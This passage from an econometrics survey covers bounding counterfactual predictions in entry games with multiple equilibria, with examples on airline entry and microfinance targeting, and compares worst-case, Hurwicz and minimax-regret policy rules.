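| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.700 |
| 0.5375 | 0.167 | 0.664 | 0.830 |

The final range runs from the smallest lower bound to the largest upper bound over the identified set, here from 0.396 to 0.830. No single pair of revenues gives a range wider than 0.25, so much of the width comes from not knowing the payoffs. The expected number of entrants is between 1.150 and 1.160. That range comes entirely from not knowing the payoffs, since equilibrium selection does not affect the number of entrants.

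The range is wide even with no subsidy. Firm 1 entered 59 per cent of the observed towns, but the model predicts that it would enter between 35 and 76 per cent of new towns of the same kind. The prediction is a range because the model again makes no assumption about which equilibrium is selected when there are several.

### Entry by airlines

Kline and Tamer apply the two-layer method to US airlines in the last quarter of 2023. At each set of payoffs, they use their construction for a known game. A market is a pair of airports. One player stands for all low-cost carriers, such as Southwest and Spirit, and the other for all other airlines. Profits depend on the size of the two cities and on how many other airports the carrier serves from each end of the route. They predict outcomes for routes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of market size among the 100 busiest airports.

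The study compares five scenarios. One changes nothing, two each remove one type of carrier, and two each make entry more profitable for one type. The increase in profit equals the largest estimated gain from being in a market of above-median size.

| Scenario | Routes with no service (%) | Average number of carrier types |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 16.1 | 1.23 |
| No change | 6.2 to 25.9 | 1.05 to 1.43 |
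| No low-cost carriers | 9.3 to 34.7 | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| No other airlines | 23.6 to 64.0 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| Low-cost entry more profitable | 3.0 to 17.4 | 1.25 to 1.66 |
| Other airlines' entry more profitable | 1.4 to 12.1 | 1.24 to 1.55 |

Sampling error contributes little to these ranges. With no change, the 95 per cent credible range for routes without service is 5.4 to 26.1, barely wider than the estimated range. When Kline and Tamer remove one type of carrier, the other faces no rival, so there is no equilibrium to select. The 40-point range without other airlines must therefore come entirely from the unknown payoffs.

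Kline and Tamer conclude that the other airlines matter more than low-cost carriers for keeping thinly served routes in service. Removing the other airlines raises the share of unserved routes above the observed 16.1 per cent under every payoff that fits the data, whereas removing low-cost carriers might not. But the two ranges in the table overlap between 23.6 and 34.7 per cent, so they do not prove that losing the other airlines would leave more routes unserved. Settling this would require bounding the difference between the two scenarios directly.

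They also suggest that subsidising low-cost carriers may have little effect on whether routes get any service. The range from 3.0 to 17.4 includes no effect, but also a fall of 13 percentage points. The evidence for subsidising the other airlines is stronger, since even the upper end of their range, 12.1, is below the observed share.

The profit figures show the problem with adding bounds described earlier. Kline and Tamer scale profits so that 1 is the most that each type could earn on average without the other. With no change, low-cost carriers earn between 0.28 and 0.79 and other airlines between 0.39 and 0.95. Adding these bounds gives a total between 0.67 and 1.74, but the correct range is narrower, from 0.78 to 1.46.

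These results use correlated equilibrium in the scenarios. Using pure equilibria instead gives almost the same numbers. The computing time of under an hour does not include estimating the payoffs. Kline and Tamer report that a naive program would be orders of magnitude slower.

They prove that the estimated ranges approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the estimated set of payoffs also approaches the true set. A tiny change in payoffs can still add or remove an equilibrium. In the entry game, for example, a town with c₁ = 0.31 and c₂ = 0.5 stops being contested if r₁ rises from 0.30 to 0.32. But the effect across all towns is gradual, because few towns have costs so close to a boundary.

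### Predicting without simulating outcomes

Kline and Tamer need a full probability distribution for the unobservables at each set of parameters. Li (March 2026) requires only some of their features, such as their medians, and does not simulate outcomes under the new policy. Instead, the outcome under the policy becomes one more unobserved variable. For an entry subsidy, the analyst combines four kinds of restriction:

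- The observed outcome is an equilibrium of the actual game.
- The new outcome is an equilibrium of the subsidised game, with the same unobserved costs.
- The costs satisfy the assumed averages or medians.
- The prediction of interest, say the expected number of entrants, equals the average number under the new outcome.

The analyst must then find every combination of payoffs and prediction that satisfies all the average restrictions. Li uses support functions for this, as Beresteanu and colleagues did for mixed equilibria. Each restriction requires some quantity to average zero. To test a combination, the analyst takes each weighted sum of these quantities, finds its largest possible value in each market, and averages those values over markets. If this average is negative for any weighted sum, no hidden costs and outcomes can make all the quantities average zero, so the analyst rejects the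 combination.

The same formulation covers mergers and new competitors, and it links the old and new outcomes in each town. Li notes that an analyst could assume that firms keep playing the old equilibrium wherever it remains one. In the running example, with shared revenues of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.50 for firm 1 alone, the subsidy of 0.1 puts firm 1's probability of entry between 0.45 and 0.70 if selection is free. Assuming that old equilibria persist narrows the range to between 0.59 and 0.66. This assumption is reasonable for firms that have already built their premises, but less so if the subsidy is large enough to make every firm reconsider.

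Weak assumptions about costs can leave a prediction without an upper limit. If only the median of the unobservables is restricted in Li's entry game, a few firms could be making enormous profits, so expected total profit has no finite upper bound. Li proves that no method can produce a finite bound under these assumptions. Limiting the variance as well makes the range finite.

The bounds can also depend on how the analyst writes a restriction. "Every cost lies between 0 and 1" and "the share of costs outside 0 to 1 averages zero" mean the same thing, but the support-function method cannot distinguish an average of exactly zero from one arbitrarily close to zero. The second version therefore lets a tiny share of towns have enormous costs, which can move other averages anywhere and may make the bounds useless. Li shows that once all such hard limits are explicit, no test on a finite sample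 can distinguish the method's answer from the exact identified set.

### Allowing for sampling error

In a finite sample, even a correct model will usually violate some inequalities slightly. Out of 100 towns, both firms might enter in 11 instead of 9. Kaido and Zhang offer a test that is valid in samples of any size and needs no simulation or resampling:

1. Divide the towns into two halves and estimate the payoffs from one half by any method.
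2. In the other half, compare the likelihood of the outcomes under these estimates with their likelihood under the best-fitting payoffs that satisfy the hypothesis.
3. Reject the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if the ratio exceeds 20.

In the full procedure, the halves also swap roles and the analyst averages the two ratios.

An incomplete model has many likelihoods for the same payoffs, one for each distribution in the core, so the likelihood ratio between two sets of payoffs is not unique. Kaido and Zhang compute it from the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart, one from the core under the hypothesis and one from the core under the estimates. Suppose the hypothesis is that both shared revenues are 0.3, and the estimates are r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 0.129. Firm 1 enters alone with probability at most 0.56 under the hypothesis and at least 0.63 under the estimates, so the hardest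 pair to distinguish gives this outcome probabilities of 0.56 and 0.63. Each town where firm 1 enters alone multiplies the likelihood ratio of the estimates to the hypothesis by 0.63/0.56 = 1.125, and each town where firm 2 enters alone multiplies it by 0.24/0.31 = 0.774. Towns with any other outcome leave it unchanged.

If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1 when firm 1 wins every contested town and lower otherwise. The product over many towns therefore also averages at most 1, even if the selection rule differs between towns. A positive random quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20, which explains the fixed cutoff.

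This robustness somewhat reduces the test's power to detect false hypotheses. If firm 1 enters alone in 63 per cent of towns, the half of the sample used for the comparison typically needs about 234 towns for the ratio to reach 20. Kaido and Zhang acknowledge that splitting the sample and using a general bound keep the test from being optimal. The test can also produce confidence intervals for predictions, by testing each possible value in turn.

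### When no payoffs fit

If the model is wrong, the identified set can be misleading before it becomes empty. In the version with unequal shared revenues, suppose the frequency of firm 1 alone rises and that of firm 2 alone falls by the same amount, while the other two frequencies stay the same.

| Frequency of firm 1 alone | Values of r₁ that fit |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.5375 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 to 0.7875 |
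| 0.71 | 0.80 only |
| 0.72 | none |

An analyst who saw only the row for 0.71 might think the data were extremely informative, when in fact the model was about to fail. Kaido and Molinari warn that confidence sets that assume the model is correct can be misleadingly small in such cases.

One approach replaces the identified set with the set of parameter values whose cores come closest to the observed distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average loss in log-likelihood from using the wrong distribution). Some value always comes closest, so this set is never empty. If the model is correct, the set equals the ordinary identified set.

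Suppose an analyst assumes that both firms have the same shared revenue but sees firm 1 alone in 60 per cent of towns and firm 2 alone in 27 per cent. No common revenue fits these frequencies, and the closest value is about 0.284, which can generate 57.3 per cent for firm 1 alone, 30.7 per cent for firm 2 alone and 8.1 per cent for both.

The test that Kaido and Molinari build on this idea works the same way whether the model is right or wrong. In their simulations it ran 228 to 3,564 times faster than an established method. But it does not correct a wrong model. A prediction based on the common revenue of 0.284 would still leave out whatever makes the two firms different, which a new policy might affect.

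### When selection differs between markets

All of this assumes that the frequency P converges as the number of towns grows. It may not converge, as the earlier example of alternating runs of towns showed, because the model does not relate selection in one town to selection in the next.

Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *A Strong Law of Large Numbers for Capacities*, give the conditions under which long-run averages still stay between the two Choquet integrals. Let X₁, X₂, … be bounded quantities, such as welfare in each town, with the same distribution under ν. They must also be pairwise independent under ν, meaning that the capacity of two events in different towns is the product of their capacities. For the entry game, the probability that firm 1 must enter both of two towns is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 if costs are independent across towns. This condition places no restriction on selection.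 If ν is a belief function, then under mild continuity conditions

ν( ∫ X₁ dν ≤ lim inf of averages ≤ lim sup of averages ≤ ∫ X₁ dν* ) = 1.

The lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest levels that the running average keeps returning to. The proof represents the capacity by a random set of possible values in each town and applies a law of large numbers for random sets. The observed average always lies in the average of these sets, which converges to the interval between the two Choquet integrals.

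Maccheroni and Marinacci note that for some capacities the running average is certain not to converge. In the entry game it might not converge, but this is not certain, because a fixed selection rule would make it converge.

Artstein's inequalities remain useful when outcome frequencies do not converge. Suppose the frequency of firm 1 alone keeps swinging between 0.40 and 0.55, while the frequencies of both firms and neither firm stay at 0.09 and 0.04. The correct payoffs must be consistent with both extremes, so r₁ lies between 0.288 and 0.4125. An analyst who stopped when the frequency was 0.40 would have found a wider but still correct range, from 0.18 to 0.4125.

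The usual measures of sampling error are less reliable. If one regional custom decides every contested town, the share of towns with firm 1 alone will be close to either 0.31 or 0.56. In a sample of 1,000 towns, the usual standard error is about 0.016, which does not account for this possible difference of 0.25.

Epstein and colleagues therefore base their confidence regions on the part of the outcome that selection cannot affect. Whether event A must happen in a town depends only on costs. The number of towns where A happens is at least the number where it must happen, which has a binomial distribution with probability ν(A). In 1,000 towns, the frequency of firm 2 alone will fall below 0.31 − 1.645 × 0.0146 = 0.286 at most about 5 per cent of the time, whatever the selection rule. The frequency of 0.27 from the earlier example therefore refutes the model with 1,000 towns. With 100 towns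 the cutoff is 0.234, so the same frequency does not refute it. Testing several events together also requires the covariance between "A must happen" and "B must happen", which is ν(A ∩ B) − ν(A)ν(B). Epstein and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for belief functions that covers this case.

Epstein and colleagues' method also avoids tuning parameters. Standard methods need them because their error distributions depend on whether the true frequency lies at an end of the range from ν(A) to ν*(A) or strictly inside it. Epstein and colleagues always use the worst case for the payoffs under test, so they don't need to know where in the range the true frequency lies.

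They go further and call the usual focus on the identified set "unjustified", since its definition assumes that frequencies converge. This seems too strong when an analyst draws towns at random from a large fixed population, because the sample frequencies then approach the population's frequencies, however selection varies within it. The objection is stronger when the data are a sequence of new markets, or when they cover every market and a few firms make connected decisions in all of them, as airlines do.

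### Between ignorance and a known rule

A model that leaves selection completely free fits data easily but tends to be uninformative. Epstein and Patel argue for assumptions between complete ignorance and full knowledge. In their problem of unseen menus, the analyst specifies a set of plausible menu distributions for each way of choosing, and this set must be the core of a 2-monotone capacity. A way of choosing can then explain the data exactly when it satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities, so the problem remains easy to compute. They consider belief functions too restrictive because such functions exclude many kinds of partial knowledge, such as the earlier example of probabilities that may be off by up to 0.1.

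The same idea applies to games. Suppose an analyst thinks contested towns are roughly a coin toss, but puts a weight of 0.4 on "anything could happen". Firm 1 then wins between 30 and 70 per cent of them. With shared revenues of 0.3, it enters alone in 38.5 to 48.5 per cent of all towns, so an observed frequency of 50 per cent is inconsistent with these revenues, although it was consistent with them when selection was unrestricted. With unequal revenues, the range of r₁ that fits narrows from between 0.24 and 0.5375 to between 0.32 and 0.46.

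The narrower set can exclude the true shared revenues if the opinion about contested towns is wrong. For example, if firm 1 actually won 76 per cent of those towns, the true shared revenues would be 0.3 each, which is outside the narrower set.

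## Choosing a policy from a range of predicted outcomes

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, lists three questions a planner has to answer to compare policies: what counts as welfare, which actions are feasible, and what can be inferred from the evidence about their consequences. Predicting the range of outcomes under each policy answers only the third. The planner also needs a rule for comparing one range with another, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices.

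Suppose a reform makes two firms in the same town get in each other's way less, so that each earns 0.4 beside a rival instead of 0.3. A firm alone still earns 0.8. By the earlier formulas, both firms must enter in 16 per cent of towns, each firm must enter alone in 32 per cent, neither enters in 4 per cent, and 16 per cent are contested. The lower average of the planner's welfare is

5(0.16) + 4(0.32) + 2(0.32) + 0(0.04) + 2(0.16) = 3.04,

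and the upper average is 3.36. Without the reform, the range is 2.81 to 3.31.

If the reform costs 0.2 per town in the same units, its net range is 2.84 to 3.16, which overlaps the range without the reform, so the decision depends on which decision rule the planner uses. At a cost of 0.6, the planner could reject the reform outright, because its best case, 2.76, would be below the worst case without it.

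### Judging a policy by its worst case

The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower average. Here that means adopting the reform, since 2.84 is more than 2.81.

Two theories from 1989 give this rule a foundation. In David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, a person's beliefs form a capacity, and the person ranks options by the Choquet integral of their utility. In Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, the person has a set of probability distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Xia, 2020) presents both as responses to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in a way that no single probability distribution can explain.

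The theories agree when the capacity is 2-monotone and the set of probabilities is its core, because the Choquet integral is then the smallest expected value in the core. Both conditions hold in the entry game with pure equilibria and unrestricted selection. The theories can disagree if the capacity is not 2-monotone, as when an optimist uses ν* in place of ν, or if the set is not a core. In the earlier example of a regulator who wants low-cost entrants, the Choquet integral was 0.633, but the maxmin rule should use 0.55, the highest average cost in contested towns when selection could not depend on costs.

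Unlike ordinary expected utility, both theories allow a preference for hedging. Suppose one project pays 1 in each town where only firm 1 enters, and another pays 1 where only firm 2 enters. Each has a lower average of 0.31. A project that pays half of each has a lower average of 0.435, because it pays 0.5 in every town with exactly one entrant, whichever firm it is. An expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent between the first two projects would also be indifferent between them and the third. Someone who never dislikes such mixtures is called uncertainty averse, and Xia recalls Schmeidler's result that a Choquet decision maker is uncertainty averse exactly when the capacity is 2-monotone.

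The argument for the worst-case rule is strongest when the worst equilibrium is a realistic forecast. Wang cites a 1994 argument by Russell Cooper that players stick to their past actions unless they have a clear reason to change. If nobody has used a product before and people want it only if their neighbours have it, they may well stay at the equilibrium with the fewest users. The rule also suits a planner who must guarantee a minimum, such as a hospital authority that has to keep every district served.

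The argument for the worst-case rule is weaker in the two-firm market, because the planner's preference for firm 1 does not push contested towns towards firm 2. Under this rule, any gain in the worst case justifies any loss in the upper part of the range, so the planner would choose the reform even though it raises the worst case by only 0.03 and lowers the best case by 0.15.

A worst-case decision maker may also pay to avoid information. In the earlier puzzle of the boxer and the wrestler, a $1 bet on heads is worth $0.50 before the witness speaks. After either report, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's worst-case value is $0. Someone who expects to apply the worst-case rule again after the report would therefore rather not hear it.

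### Weighting the two ends

Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to give weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. For the reform, the comparison is between

2.84α + 3.16(1 − α) and 2.81α + 3.31(1 − α).

The reform is better only if α is above 5/6, so it takes a very cautious planner to adopt it.

The weighted average is itself a Choquet integral, for the capacity αν + (1 − α)ν*. Because no prediction set in the entry game has more than two outcomes, this capacity is additive when the weights are equal, and it gives the same average as tossing a fair coin in every contested town. If a town had three equilibria with welfare of 0, 4 and 5, the equal-weight rule would value it at 2.5, and changing the middle value to 1 would not affect the result.

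The rule can describe people who are not uniformly cautious. Xia cites 1991 experiments by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky in which people preferred uncertain bets on subjects they felt they knew well. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) characterises a wider class of preferences that combine a pessimistic and an optimistic Choquet integral, and lets the best and worst cases come from different sets of scenarios. These results do not establish which α a planner should use. Later data about firms could contradict a coin-toss forecast but not the choice of α = 0.5, which is not a claim about firms.

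### Comparing policies by regret

Regret is the gap between the welfare a policy delivers and the welfare the best available policy would have delivered in the same circumstances. The minimax-regret rule, which goes back to Leonard Savage, chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If selection before the reform places no limit on selection after it, a planner who rejects the reform could get 2.81 when adopting it would have given 3.16, a regret of as much as 0.35. A planner who adopts it could get 2.84 when rejecting it would have given 3.31, a regret of as much as 0.47. The planner should therefore reject the reform under the minimax-regret rule, although the worst-case rule favored adopting it.

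| | No reform | Reform at a cost of 0.2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2.81 | 2.84 | Reform |
| Best case | 3.31 | 3.16 | No reform |
| Equal weights | 3.06 | 3.00 | No reform |
| Largest regret | 0.35 | 0.47 | No reform |

The last two rows agree because, with two policies and unrestricted selection, the policy with the smaller maximum regret is always the one whose range has the higher midpoint. A planner who uses minimax regret to choose one policy for every town will therefore act as if the midpoint were a good forecast, even though minimax regret does not assume that it is.

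Manski favours minimax regret over the usual practice of testing whether a new treatment works and adopting it only if the test is positive. He and Aleksey Tetenov objected in 2016 that such tests fix the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent without a rationale and don't account for how much patients lose from each kind of error. Minimax regret accounts for the size of the loss, and a planner who uses it doesn't need to accept one theory and reject its rivals before acting.

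One objection to minimax regret is that the ranking of two policies can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose the planner could also order a larger reform with net welfare anywhere from 2.00 to 3.50. Its maximum regret is 3.31 − 2.00 = 1.31, which rules it out. But doing nothing now has a maximum regret of 3.50 − 2.81 = 0.69, and the original reform has one of 3.50 − 2.84 = 0.66, so adding the larger reform makes the original one the best choice. Under the worst-case rule, adding a policy never reverses the ranking of two others.

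The planner can lower the maximum regret by reforming only some towns, chosen at random. If the planner reforms a share δ, the regret is at most 0.47δ when the reform is harmful and 0.35(1 − δ) when it is beneficial. The two are equal at δ = 0.43, where the maximum regret is 0.20 instead of 0.35. A partial reform would also show what firms do under the new conditions. But it treats identical towns differently, which a government may have trouble defending.

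When the planner has data from an experiment, the best split depends on how well the results carry over to the population of interest. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a 2012 result by Jörg Stoye for this case. If doubt about whether the results carry over is small relative to the sampling error, the planner should follow the sign of the estimated effect. With more doubt, the planner should randomise, and with enough doubt, ignore the data. Few such rules have known formulas, which is why policymakers often cannot use them, according to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025). The paper develops a way to approximate them numerically.

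### How selection before and after the reform is linked

The regrets of 0.35 and 0.47 come from the range of the reform's gain, which before the cost runs from 3.04 − 3.31 = −0.27 to 3.36 − 2.81 = 0.55. The lowest gain occurs only if firm 1 wins every contested town without the reform and firm 2 wins them all with it. A change in revenue might shift some expectations, but reversing all of them would be strange.

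Suppose instead that a town keeps its equilibrium whenever the reform leaves its prediction set unchanged. Then only towns with a firm whose cost is between 0.3 and 0.4 can change, because the reform makes those firms willing to enter beside a rival.

| c₁ | c₂ | Before | After | Probability | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | (1,0) | (1,1) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
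| 0.3 to 0.4 | Below 0.3 | (0,1) | (1,1) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Contested | (1,1) | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Contested | (1,0) | 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Contested | (0,1) | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0 |

In the last row, the reform can lower welfare. Firm 2 becomes willing to enter regardless of what firm 1 does, so firm 1 loses any of these towns it used to win.

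The total gain is between 0.05 and 0.23, a range less than a quarter as wide as before, although the range of welfare under each policy has not changed. If an analyst published only the welfare ranges, 2.81 to 3.31 and 3.04 to 3.36, readers could not tell which range for the gain was right.

If the reform costs 0.04 and selection is linked, the planner should adopt it, because it produces a net gain whichever firm the towns favour. With unlinked selection, it could still produce a net loss of 0.31. If the reform costs 0.2, its net gain under linked selection lies between −0.15 and 0.03. The planner should still reject it under minimax regret, but the largest regret from doing so is 0.03, compared with 0.35 under unlinked selection. If the planner can reform only some of the towns, the share that minimises the largest regret is 17 per cent under linked selection, compared with 43 per cent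 under unlinked selection.

Data on current outcomes can matter even more. Suppose firm 1 now wins 76 per cent of contested towns, as in the earlier example with equal revenues of 0.3, and would continue to do so without the reform. Welfare without the reform is then 2.81 + 0.5(0.76) = 3.19. The reform yields at most 3.16 after its cost, so it should now be rejected even under the worst-case rule. The reform was preferable under that rule before only because the comparison didn't use data on current outcomes.

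### Costs and benefits that no policy can change

When selection is linked, the worst-case rule also has a weakness that the regret rule avoids. Suppose regional custom decides every contested town, with or without the reform. If custom favours firm 2, net welfare is 2.84 with the reform and 2.81 without it. If custom favours firm 1, the figures are 3.16 and 3.31. A planner who follows the worst-case rule compares only the first pair and adopts the reform.

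A fact unrelated to the reform can change the decision under this rule. If custom favours firm 1 because officials are corrupt, and each town loses 1 in other ways from their corruption, the second pair becomes 2.16 and 2.31. That pair is now the worst case, so a planner following the rule rejects the reform, even though its effect under each custom is unchanged. Regret is unaffected, because the loss of 1 cancels when the planner compares two policies under the same custom.

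The same difference appears between two robust Bayesian rules that Kitagawa and Martinalli consider for central banks. One minimises the worst-case posterior expected loss, and the other minimises the posterior average of the worst-case regret. A part of the loss that varies with the unknown parameters but not with the interest rate can change the first rule's recommendation but not the second's. This is a good reason to prefer regret when much of what the planner cares about is outside their control.

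### When past selection predicts future selection

Canen and Song give a condition that links equilibrium selection across policies. If a policy doesn't change the set of equilibria at some payoff state (a full description of what every firm would earn), then it must not change the probability of any equilibrium at that state either.

The condition compares towns with the same payoffs. Because the reform changes a town's payoffs, a reformed town should behave like towns that already had a shared revenue of 0.4. This differs from assuming that each town keeps its old equilibrium.

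If such towns exist, the prediction does not require a model of the game. If their average welfare is 3.20 and their costs have the same distribution as elsewhere, the predicted welfare under the reform is 3.20 before subtracting the cost. Canen and Song prove that this extrapolation agrees with the equilibrium prediction if their condition holds and the policy changes only something that all the firms observe. If the policy would move payoffs outside the range of the data in 10 per cent of markets, the predicted probability that a firm enters becomes a range 10 percentage points wide. The method does not cover mergers or policies that remove an available action.

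One test of the method used the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport until its repeal in 2014. Predictions from earlier data matched Southwest's and United's later entry decisions well. In simulations where the policy also changed how firms select equilibria, the true outcome could fall outside the predicted bounds, but only slightly when the policy change was small.

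The main threat to the condition is that a policy can change how firms coordinate. An earlier version of Canen and Song's paper describes two firms that have settled on firm 1 entering alone. A new policy brings official studies and press reports, which both firms read. They could start coordinating on those reports even if the policy leaves both old equilibria in place. This is more likely after a long public debate about a major reform than after a routine fee adjustment.

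### Choosing whom to inform about microfinance

Wang applies the worst-case rule to a problem with far more than two policies. A planner can offer a treatment, such as an invitation to an information meeting, to a limited number of households in a village. Each household then decides whether to take out a small loan, and is more likely to do so if it expects its neighbours to. The planner looks for the list of invitations that maximises

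the share of households that borrow in the least favourable equilibrium.

Because the households' decisions are strategic complements, the worst equilibrium for the planner is the least one, which the planner can compute without finding the others. The planner therefore does not have to minimise over selection rules for each list, and only has to choose the list whose least equilibrium gives the best outcome.

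The remaining difficulty is the number of lists. There are about 10³⁴ ways to invite 25 of 250 households. Wang therefore uses a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no invitations.
2. For each household not yet invited, compute the least equilibrium that would result from inviting it as well.
3. Invite the household that raises borrowing most.
4. Repeat until the invitations run out.

The greedy algorithm takes 5,950 equilibrium computations instead of 10³⁴, but it can miss households that add much more together than separately. Suppose inviting either of two sisters alone produces 1 extra borrower, but inviting both produces 10. Two other households produce 2 each. With two invitations, the algorithm chooses the other two households and gets 4 extra borrowers instead of 10.

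Wang bounds this loss. The algorithm achieves at least a fraction

(1/ξ)(1 − e^(−ξγ))

of the best possible value. Here γ measures how close the separate effects of invitations come to accounting for their joint effect, and ξ measures how much the effect of an invitation can shrink as others are added. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both were 0.5, the guarantee would be 44 per cent of the best value. Wang does not know their values in general, so the formula offers limited reassurance, although the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee.

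A second loss comes from estimating the households' preferences. Wang shows that the bound on this loss shrinks at the rate log(n)/√n, where n is the number of people in the data. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 therefore cuts the bound to about a fifth of its size. The loss from the greedy algorithm does not shrink with more data.

Wang calls the sum of these losses regret. In the second version of the paper, Wang clarifies that this regret compares the chosen list with the best list when both are evaluated under the least favourable selection rule. It therefore differs from the regret in the minimax-regret rule. A list with zero regret in Wang's sense could still do much worse than another list in a more favourable equilibrium.

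The application uses data from 43 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, where the lender Bharatha Swamukti Samsthe had invited teachers, shopkeepers and leaders of self-help groups to its meetings. Wang estimated preferences separately for each village and found strategic complements in 16 of them. For those 16, the algorithm selected a new invitation list of the same length as the lender's. Predicted borrowing in the worst case was 20 to 270 per cent higher than under the lender's list, and 116 per cent higher on average. The largest percentage gain was from about 4 to 13 per cent of households.

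In all 16 villages, the lowest predicted borrowing under the new list exceeds the highest under the lender's list, so the planner would prefer the new list under any of the rules discussed here. In 12 of the villages, the model has only one equilibrium under the lender's list. Most of the predicted gain therefore seems to come from choosing better households rather than from protection against bad equilibria.

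Wang computed these gains from the fitted model, and nobody has observed them. The calculation treats the model's estimates as true and chooses the lists that do best according to them. Choosing lists this way tends to favour households whose influence the model overestimates. In one village, the model predicts that 48 per cent of households would borrow under the lender's list, but only 19 per cent did. Well-connected leaders may still be poor targets, as the model's estimates suggest, perhaps because they can borrow elsewhere. A trial that randomly assigned villages to the two kinds of list would test this directly.

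Evidence from monetary policy also suggests caution about treating estimates as true. Kitagawa and Martinalli simulated interest-rate decisions under a rule that treats them as true and a Bayesian rule that allows for estimation error. The first rule's median expected regret was almost eight times the second's when the central bank surprised markets each period, and three times the second's when it announced its plans in advance.

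The best policy also depends on the objective. The lender wants households to borrow more, but more borrowing does not necessarily make them better off, so a planner who cared about their welfare would have to maximise something else.

### Choosing a statistical test

A statistical test is also a decision, and an incomplete model gives only a range for the test's error rates. Kaido and Zhang applied Choquet expected utility to this problem in 2023. Since errors are losses, the worst-case expected loss is the Choquet integral of the loss with respect to the conjugate capacity.

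In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, firm 1 enters alone in at most 56 per cent of towns under the first hypothesis and in at least 63 per cent under the second. With data from 300 towns, an analyst could reject the first hypothesis if firm 1 enters alone in 179 or more of them.

The chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most about 11 per cent, reached when firm 1 wins every contested town, and the chance of wrongly keeping it is at most about 10 per cent, reached when firm 2 wins them all. If each error carries a loss of 1, the two Choquet risks add up to about 0.22.

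If the loss from wrongly keeping the first hypothesis is 5 instead, the total for this cutoff is 0.63. Lowering the cutoff to 174 raises the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis to 26 per cent but reduces the chance of wrongly keeping it to 3 per cent, for a total of 0.42. The analyst should then use the lower cutoff, even though a conventional test, which limits the chance of wrong rejection to 5 per cent, would require a higher one.
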